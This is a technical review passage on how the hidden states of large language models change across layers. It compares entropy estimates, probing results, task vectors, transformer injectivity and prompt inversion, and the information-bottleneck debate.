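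Skean and colleagues also compared several measures of the hidden states with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. Nearly all the associations were strong and negative, so layers with lower entropy tended to score higher. But the association was also negative for DiME, which measures how well a layer matches two misspelled copies of the same text. Layers that matched the copies better did worse on the tasks, although the paper's framework treats such robustness as a sign of quality.

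### The same questions decoded in two ways

Predicting the next token works best at the end of the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the logit lens to decode every layer's hidden states on Wikipedia text. Perplexity fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 in the last layer.

Their most useful comparison is on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. With the logit lens, the larger models' accuracy stayed flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose sharply. The team also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of the activations, on each layer's hidden states for the same questions. Its accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth and then fell. A trained probe can therefore find information about the answers in layers where the model's own decoder can't yet use it.

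Part of the difference could come from the decoder, which is trained to decode the last layer. A check in three models used the Tuned Lens, which learns a small correction to apply to each layer before decoding. The curves looked much the same.

These results support the idea that later layers put the hidden states into a form the decoder can use. This need not raise matrix entropy. For example, rotating all the hidden states together towards the decoder's directions would improve the logit lens's accuracy but leave matrix entropy unchanged.

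The drop in probe accuracy in the late layers is less certain. The team trained every probe for one pass over the data at the same learning rate, but hidden states have much larger norms in late layers than in middle ones, and a learning rate that suits one norm may not suit another. Unless the team rescaled the hidden states first, some of the drop could come from how it trained the probes.

### Shared words and shared meaning

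A good embedding should place two texts close together if they mean the same thing, even if they use different words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this at every layer in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They used pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter KaLM model built on Gemma 3.

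Each test item consists of an anchor text, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that shares most of the anchor's words but has a different meaning. One anchor describes people near a table with open pizza boxes, and in its distractor the boxes are closed. A layer succeeds if the anchor $a$ and the paraphrase $p$ are closer to each other than either is to the distractor $q$:

$$\mathrm{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\mathrm{dist}(a,q),\ \mathrm{dist}(p,q)\}$$

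The team rescaled all embeddings to length 1 before measuring distances. Choosing the closest pair at random would succeed a third of the time. The items came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements that provided 125,000 triplets, and SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 groups of image captions.

When the team averaged the vectors of all tokens, success often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in the upper ones, whereas with only the last token's vector it stagnated or improved slowly over the same depths. The pretrained and instruction-tuned models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in the later layers, and still failed often on SugarCrepe++. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor names a different person or place, but struggled on SugarCrepe++ when only an attribute or a relation changed.

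Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recover each input token from its hidden state. The probe did well in the earliest layers, did worst around the middle, improved somewhat later, and got worse again near the end. MTEB scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, dipped in the intermediate layers, and recovered near the top. Clustering and reranking scores did not show this dip.

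The dip lies at about 40% to 60% of the depth, where prompt entropy is at its lowest or has just started to rise. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the model is "maximally compressed but not maximally meaningful" there. Hidden states separate cleanly by meaning only after entropy has begun to rise. This is strong evidence that abstract content is not clearest at the entropy minimum.

#### A possible effect of the first token

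The dip in the averaged embeddings may partly come from massive activations. The paper's formula averages over all tokens, including the first, whose vector in the middle layers can be about 100 times as long as the others.

Suppose an anchor has ten ordinary tokens with the same vector of length 1, and its paraphrase has 13 tokens with that vector. The distractor has nine such tokens and one whose vector is perpendicular to theirs, also of length 1. The anchor then has the same entropy as the paraphrase, and the distractor's is higher. If each text also has a first token whose vector has length 100 and is perpendicular to all the others, the anchor's entropy is closer to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's.

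| Tokens in the average | Anchor to paraphrase | Anchor to distractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens only | 0 | 0.11 | success |
| With the first token | 0.030 | 0.014 | failure |

Rescaling removes the effect of the paraphrase's extra tokens only if the average excludes the first token. When the first token is included, the extra tokens change the direction of the average, which gives the distractor an advantage because it is as long as the anchor. Distractors made by replacing or swapping a few words will often have this advantage. The last token's vector isn't affected in this way, which fits the weaker dip there.

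The first token can't explain everything, however, because the token-identity probe treats each token separately, so one unusual token hardly affects its score. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe that identifies which sense of a word a text uses also did worse at intermediate depths. The KaLM model's task scores dip similarly although its entropy stays roughly constant across the layers, so the dip doesn't require low entropy.

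#### Disagreement about MTEB

The MTEB results conflict with the earlier ones. Rizwan and colleagues found that scores usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found peaks between 25% and 75% of the model's depth.

The two groups used different models and only some of the same tasks. For example, Rizwan and colleagues included retrieval, which is not among the 32 tasks of Skean and colleagues. Late peaks are also expected in models trained to produce embeddings at their last layer, but Rizwan and colleagues report them for the ordinary Llama and Gemma models too, so this training can't be the whole explanation. Running both sets of tasks on the same model would show whether the models or the tasks explain the difference.

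### Task identity in in-context learning

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. For instance, a model should complete "c →" with "d" after the examples "a → b" and "b → c", but with "C" after "a → A" and "b → B".

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured how clearly each layer distinguishes such tasks. They used five letter tasks and five list tasks, such as returning the first item of a list. For each task they wrote 100 prompts, normally with 15 examples each, and recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer. Their measure, task-distance normalized variance (TDNV), compares the spread within tasks to the distance between them. For two tasks $t$ and $t'$ it is

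$$\frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\|\bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_{t'}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average hidden state for task $t$, and $\mathrm{var}_t$ is the average squared distance of the task's hidden states from it. If both variances are 1 and the averages are 2 apart, TDNV is 0.25. (The printed formula adds up all pairs of tasks, but the paper treats 1 as the point where spread and separation are equal, which fits an average over pairs.)

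TDNV fell and then rose with depth in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J, DeepSeek-Coder and Mamba. The layer where it was lowest was the best one for extracting a task vector. A task vector is a hidden state taken from a prompt with examples and inserted into the model while it processes a prompt without any. If the model then performs the task, the vector must carry information about which task it is. The vectors came from prompts with a dummy query, so they couldn't simply contain the answer to the real one. Beyond the layer with the lowest TDNV, task vectors worked less well, while decoding the answer directly from the hidden state worked better.

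The controls show convincingly that TDNV tracks task information the model has learned to extract, which none of the entropy studies has shown for entropy. TDNV was flat across the layers of a randomly initialised Amber-6.7B model, and the fall and rise developed during training. The pattern also vanished when all the examples in the prompt were wrong. With up to 40% wrong examples, the lowest TDNV stayed below 1 and the model still performed nearly as well.

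#### Why this isn't a fall in entropy

Jiang and colleagues call the fall in entropy compression and the rise expansion. The early layers compress the variation between prompts for the same task while keeping different tasks apart. Entropy is calculated without regard to which prompt belongs to which task.

In the example with a TDNV of 0.25, the variation within tasks could lie along one direction or spread evenly over 99, all perpendicular to the line between the two averages. TDNV would be the same in both cases, but the effective rank, with the overall average subtracted, would be 2 in the first and about 20 in the second. If the hidden states of both tasks lay mixed together on one line, the effective rank would be 1, but TDNV would be very large. TDNV also uses only the last token of each prompt, so a long first-token vector can't produce its minimum, though it can lower prompt entropy.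 In Mamba, TDNV clearly falls and then rises while prompt entropy stays fairly flat, which also suggests that the two measures can behave differently.

The cause of the late rise in TDNV is less clear. Jiang and colleagues suggest that later layers bring in the query and work out the answer. But they say in one place that the query is fixed and in another that they average over different queries. If the query is fixed, every prompt for a task has the same correct answer, so different answers can't explain the growing spread.

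In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Gemma models eight labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new text to classify. They measured the effective dimension of the last token's hidden states across queries, which is a count of the directions in which those states vary. In Llama 2 70B, it rose and then fell across the layers, the opposite of the pattern above.

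The team also tested how well a classifier could separate the labels at each layer. Separation improved quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. After that, the direction that separated the labels turned towards the difference between the decoder's vectors for the label words. In this setting, later layers seem to concentrate the hidden states along directions useful for the output rather than expand them. This doesn't contradict the TDNV results, which concern separation between tasks, not between labels within a task. But it does count against a general rule that models expand their hidden states to produce an answer.

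### Abstract content and high intrinsic dimension

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* links abstract content to expansion instead of compression. It measures intrinsic dimension at the last token of 20-token passages. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, the main peak in dimension starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20 of 32. In OPT 6.7B it comes later, at about layers 17 to 23.

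The team then trained small neural networks to extract different kinds of information from each layer. Accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning, such as detecting two swapped words or a word that doesn't fit, generally reached its highest level within the peak and stayed there. Accuracy in classifying sentiment and toxic language levelled off at the same depth. From about the start of the peak, sentence length became harder to recover. Particular words became harder to detect after the first few layers and easier again after the peak, much as token identity did in the study by Rizwan and colleagues.

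In Llama 3 8B, these layers also have very low matrix entropy. The same probe results could therefore support a theory that abstraction needs few directions or one that it needs many. They show the depth at which abstract content becomes easy to extract, but not which geometric property makes it easy to extract.

The steady accuracy on meaning also seems to conflict with the dips that Rizwan and colleagues found. The two groups' different methods of extracting the information may explain this. A small neural network can combine activations non-linearly, whereas distances between embeddings reflect whichever features dominate the vectors. A layer can therefore contain information about meaning even if nearest neighbours mostly share words.

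In two studies, hidden states also tended to predict brain activity best at or near the layers with high intrinsic dimension. Antonello and Cheng (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well its hidden states predicted activity in brain areas that process language. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used image captions to predict activity in visual areas. In the Qwen3 and KaLM embedding models it tested, predictions were best just after the last phase of high intrinsic dimension.

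### Testing whether entropy matters

Two properties that change direction at similar depths are correlated, but in this case only weakly. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so a 32-layer curve contains far fewer than 32 independent observations. Hidden states also start close to the input embeddings and end in a form suited to the decoder, so many properties will change direction somewhere in between, even if none of them influences the others.

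A better test would be to change the entropy and repeat the embedding tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran these tasks only on intact models, not on the version of Llama 3 8B whose entropy collapse they had prevented. If the altered model's embeddings still peaked in the middle layers, low matrix entropy couldn't be the cause of the peak. The variable-width models of Wu and colleagues would allow a similar test without damaging a trained network, because their middle layers avoid the collapse.

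A simpler test, which needs no change to the model, is to leave the first token's vector out of both the entropy calculation and the averaged embeddings and compare the layers again. If the entropy valley mostly disappeared but the middle layers kept their advantage, the valley would have little to do with how well those layers represent the text.

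## Whether a change in entropy means information lost or added

Yang and colleagues treat entropy as a direct measure of information. In their account, the first three layers compress the input, after which the network "enriches hidden state representations and expands contextual information". Getting from an entropy curve to this account takes three assumptions:

1. The estimate rises and falls with the Shannon entropy of the hidden states.
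2. A fall in entropy means that the model has discarded information about the text.
3. A rise in entropy means that the model has added information about the context.

None of these holds in general. The third is mathematically impossible for the hidden states of a whole text, although the hidden state of a single token can gain information.

### Uncertainty about the text

Shannon entropy measures information about the input only if the randomness comes from which text the model reads. If the model reads one of 1,024 equally likely texts, the hidden states at any layer have an entropy of at most 10 bits, no matter how many activations they contain.

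The entropy of a histogram measures how varied the activations are in the texts the researchers ran. If they ran only one text, the Shannon entropy of its hidden states is zero at every layer, because there is no uncertainty about which text it was. A histogram of the same hidden states can still have an entropy of several bits, and this entropy can change from layer to layer.

The usual measure of how much the hidden states $Z$ reveal about the text $X$ is mutual information:

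$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the hidden states when we know the text. A trained language model normally computes its hidden states without randomness, so this term is zero and the mutual information equals $H(Z)$. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* that earlier studies of entropy and dimension in language models used approximations and did not estimate mutual information with the input.

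### Why layers can't add information about the text

According to the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about its source. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, applied it to the layers of a neural network. For hidden states $Z^1$ to $Z^L$, it reads

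$$H(X) \geq I(X;Z^1) \geq I(X;Z^2) \geq \dots \geq I(X;Z^L)$$

Each layer computes its hidden states as a fixed function of the previous layer's. That function can map two different tables of hidden states to the same table, but it can't map one table to two. For example, four equally likely tables have an entropy of 2 bits. If the next layer merges two of them, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy falls to 1.5 bits. If it merges none, the entropy stays at 2 bits.

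The rise from layer 3 to layer 32 therefore can't be a rise in the Shannon entropy of the whole text's residual stream. Knowledge stored in the weights doesn't increase that entropy either. After "The capital of France is", a middle layer may add a vector that stands for "Paris", which is enrichment in the everyday sense, but the text already determines that vector.

Geiger (2020) argued in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that estimates don't have to obey the inequality. For instance, a histogram estimate with fixed-width bins can rise just because the activations have grown, even though the layer has added no information.

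The inequality also applies differently if Yang and colleagues measured each block's output before the residual addition, because that output is not a function of the previous block's output alone and can have higher entropy. For example, one block might output the same vector for every text, and the next block a different vector for each. Even then, no block's output can have more entropy than the text.

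### How a single position can gain information

The inequality covers all positions together. Attention can copy information from one position to another, and the second position then contains more than before.

For example, a text might consist of two independent tokens, $A$ and $B$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each position starts with a single activation equal to its own token. An attention block then reads $A$ from the first position and adds $2A$ to the second, whose value becomes $B + 2A$. This is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value corresponds to exactly one pair of tokens.

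| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Both positions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| After attention | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The average entropy per position rises from 1 bit to 1.5, but only because the second position now contains a copy of $A$. The first position's entropy can't rise, because the causal mask hides later tokens from it. In general, the hidden state at position $t$ can have at most the entropy of the first $t$ tokens.

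"Expands contextual information" therefore reasonably describes what may happen at single positions. Cho and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They analysed each position separately with a learned binary code, and their estimates rose with depth.

A histogram of pooled activations is much weaker evidence. In the example, with bins 1 wide and all four possible texts pooled, the histogram's entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.81. But it would also have risen, to 1.5 bits, if the second position had copied nothing and only tripled its own value, from 0 or 1 to 0 or 3. A better test would be to train a probe at each layer to recover earlier tokens from a later position's hidden state.

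### Different prompts keep different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. This result conflicts with the assumption that falling entropy means discarded information.

In an injective model, different texts always produce different hidden states, so the Shannon entropy of the hidden states equals that of the text at every layer. For 100,000 equally likely prompts, the true entropy would be 16.6 bits at layer 1, layer 3 and layer 32.

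The proof looks at the squared distance between the last-token states $r$ of two prompts $s$ and $s'$, as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

The model's components are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed weights for which $g$ is not zero, for instance by making one attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore make $g$ nonzero with probability 1. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs of prompts at once. Gradient descent preserves the property because its steps can't map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero.

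The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends it to the last token's state at every layer, but von Strauss notes that the argument doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are common in practice. Direct tests are therefore more convincing for real models.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. The smallest distances between two states were as follows:

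| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |

(Another comparison in the paper gives 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral at the last layer, without explaining the difference.) Much of the increase probably comes from the vectors getting longer. Von Strauss found that distances in Llama 3 and Qwen models grow with depth but stay roughly stable after rescaling for the norm.

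The table doesn't include layer 3, where Yang and colleagues found the lowest entropy, but the result for the last layer rules out two prompts sharing the same hidden states at layer 3. If they did, every later layer would compute the same values for both, and their last-layer states would be identical.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm, SIPIT, takes the states of all positions at one layer. It tries first tokens until the model reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each, while trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes. It also recovered 10-token prompts from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights rounded to 4 bits. Recovery from the last token's state alone is possible in principle,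 but the team leaves an efficient method to future work.

### Differences too small to use

Injectivity is a weak guarantee in one respect, because any difference counts, however small. A model could shrink a detail of the text until no later layer responded to it and still be injective. For most purposes, that detail would be lost. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical criterion, treating a model as invertible if one can actually find a function that recovers its inputs.

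Noise is one way to make such losses measurable. Suppose someone reads a hidden state with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every activation, and has to decide which of two equally likely prompts produced it. If the two states are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the probability of a wrong guess is

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the closest Llama pair at the last layer, with $\Delta = 0.62$, the error is about 0.1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 38% at $\sigma = 1$, not much better than a coin toss.

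With noisy readings, the available information can rise or fall with depth. If a layer doubles all activations and the noise stays the same, the prompts become easier to tell apart. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the noise affects only the reading, not what the next layer receives. If the noise were part of the network, later layers couldn't recover the information it destroyed.

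Rounding has a similar effect. von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no identical pairs at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible, because rounding hidden states can make nearby states identical, while rounding the weights gives a slightly different model whose hidden states can still take finely graded values. Most of von Strauss's identical pairs were in the deeper layers, where Yang and colleagues' entropy estimates for Llama are highest. If a coarse reading lost more where estimated entropy is low, one would expect most of the pairs near layer 3.

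### The dispute over compression in small networks

A similar argument took place over much smaller networks. Under the information bottleneck theory, a good hidden layer $T$ keeps what it needs to predict the label $Y$ and drops the rest of the input $X$. It minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much prediction matters relative to compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks, with layers of 2 to 12 neurons, to sort 4,096 artificial 12-bit patterns into two classes. The neurons used the tanh function, which keeps outputs between −1 and 1. The researchers divided this range into 30 bins to estimate mutual information. Early in training, the hidden layers gained information about the labels. In a much longer second phase, their estimated information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic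 gradient descent and believed it largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) showed that the compression phase disappeared when tanh was replaced with ReLU, a function with no upper limit. The paper explained this using a single neuron that computes $\tanh(wx)$ for a normally distributed input $x$. As the weight $w$ grows from zero, the outputs spread over more bins and the estimate rises. When $w$ is very large, almost all outputs are close to −1 or 1 and fall into two bins, so the estimate drops to about 1 bit.

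They also found that networks can compress when trained without random sampling of the data, and can generalise well without compressing. For a continuous input, the true mutual information is generally infinite, so the finite estimates depend on binning, which the network itself does not do.

Saxe and colleagues did find that when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part during training, even though their total information about the input could rise. A model can therefore filter out irrelevant details without reducing the total.

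Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, found that binned entropy in ordinary networks followed how tightly inputs of the same class clustered. In the original tanh network, the true mutual information is constant at 12 bits, the entropy of 4,096 equally likely patterns, and the binned estimates approach this value as the bins get narrower. The team also trained networks with noise added to every hidden neuron, so that information could be lost. In these networks, compression occurred when inputs of the same class clustered so tightly that the noise blurred them together.

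However, low information and tight clusters don't always occur together. Adilova and colleagues compared about 500 networks with noise and found that the relationship could reverse depending on the training settings. Strong noise, for example, lowers mutual information without drawing the hidden states closer together.

The argument about true mutual information also applies to Llama and Mistral, because they compute their hidden states without noise, but the tanh explanation doesn't, because their activation functions have no upper limit.

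The clustering explanation applies only in part. The earlier studies treated the combination of bins across all neurons in a layer as one outcome, so their estimate fell when different inputs shared a combination. This method stops working in wide layers. In an image network tested by Goldfeld and colleagues, two bins per neuron were enough to give nearly every one of 10,000 images its own combination. Pooling individual activations into one histogram avoids this problem but doesn't show whether hidden states cluster. If Yang and colleagues pooled activations in this way, the fall in their histogram estimate isn't evidence of clustering. Nearest-neighbour estimates on whole hidden states respond to both clustering and the length of the vectors.

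### Expansion and compression during training

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied the information bottleneck theory to large language models. They avoided differential entropy, partly because it depends on scale, and used the soft-entropy estimator, which Conklin had described in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Rescale each hidden state to length 1, which gives $\bar{z}$.
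2. Draw $n$ random points $w_1, \dots, w_n$ on the sphere of radius 1. The team used 100.
3. Divide each hidden state among the points with a softmax of its cosines to them:

$$q_i(\bar z) = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot \bar z/\varepsilon)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(w_j \cdot \bar z/\varepsilon)}$$

4. Average these shares over all tokens, compute the Shannon entropy of the average, and divide by $\ln n$.

The temperature $\varepsilon$ controls how sharply the softmax favours the nearest points. The result is close to 1 if the hidden states point in many directions and lower if they point in similar ones.

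The soft-entropy estimate doesn't depend on vector length, so growing norms can't raise it. A long first-token vector also has little effect, because each token has equal weight, which is 1/512 of the average in a 512-token text. Plotting soft entropy by layer would therefore be a useful check on the two-stage pattern, but Conklin and colleagues average the entropy over all layers.

To estimate mutual information, the researchers take the entropy of all the hidden states and subtract the average entropy of those that share the same current token, or the same last two to four tokens. They do the same for the tokens that follow. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model, information about both the current and the following tokens rose at first. Information about the current token then slowly fell, while information about the following ones held steady. The 32-billion-parameter version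 behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter version never achieved much compression. The researchers claim only that their estimates are comparable for a fixed sample of text, not that they measure the true entropy of the hidden states.

These phases occur over the course of training, while the two-stage pattern occurs across the layers of a finished model, so neither result is evidence for the other. The order is also reversed, because expansion comes first during training but entropy falls first across the layers. The data-processing inequality applies to the layers of one model but not to successive versions of it, because a later version doesn't compute its hidden states from those of an earlier one.

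Conklin and colleagues call a model optimally compressed when its information about the following tokens equals its information about the preceding ones. They treat the second quantity as an upper limit on the first and attribute apparent violations to sparse data. But if only the current token counts as the input, exact values can exceed the limit too, because a model can also use earlier context. In the two-token example, suppose that $A$ has four equally likely values instead of two and that the next token repeats it. If the second position contains both tokens, it has 1 bit of information about the current token, $B$, and 2 bits about the next one. The ratio of the two quantities may still be a useful measure, since it had a correlation of 0.52 with average benchmark performance across 47 models.

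### Weaker interpretations of entropy curves

Low matrix entropy means that the hidden states are concentrated in a few directions, even if the long BOS vector is the main reason for this in Llama 3 8B.

A fall in a nearest-neighbour entropy estimate can show that hidden states are clustering, if they have first been rescaled to the same length. Clustering makes tokens harder to tell apart when their hidden states are read at low precision, although an exact reading can still separate them.

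Later layers can also make information easier to extract, which would fit the late improvement in decoded predictions. Suppose a hidden state contains two independent bits, $A$ and $B$, and a linear probe has to determine whether they differ. It can be right for at most three of the four combinations. If an MLP block adds a third activation that is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they don't, a linear probe can be right for all four, even though the Shannon entropy of the hidden state stays at 2 bits.
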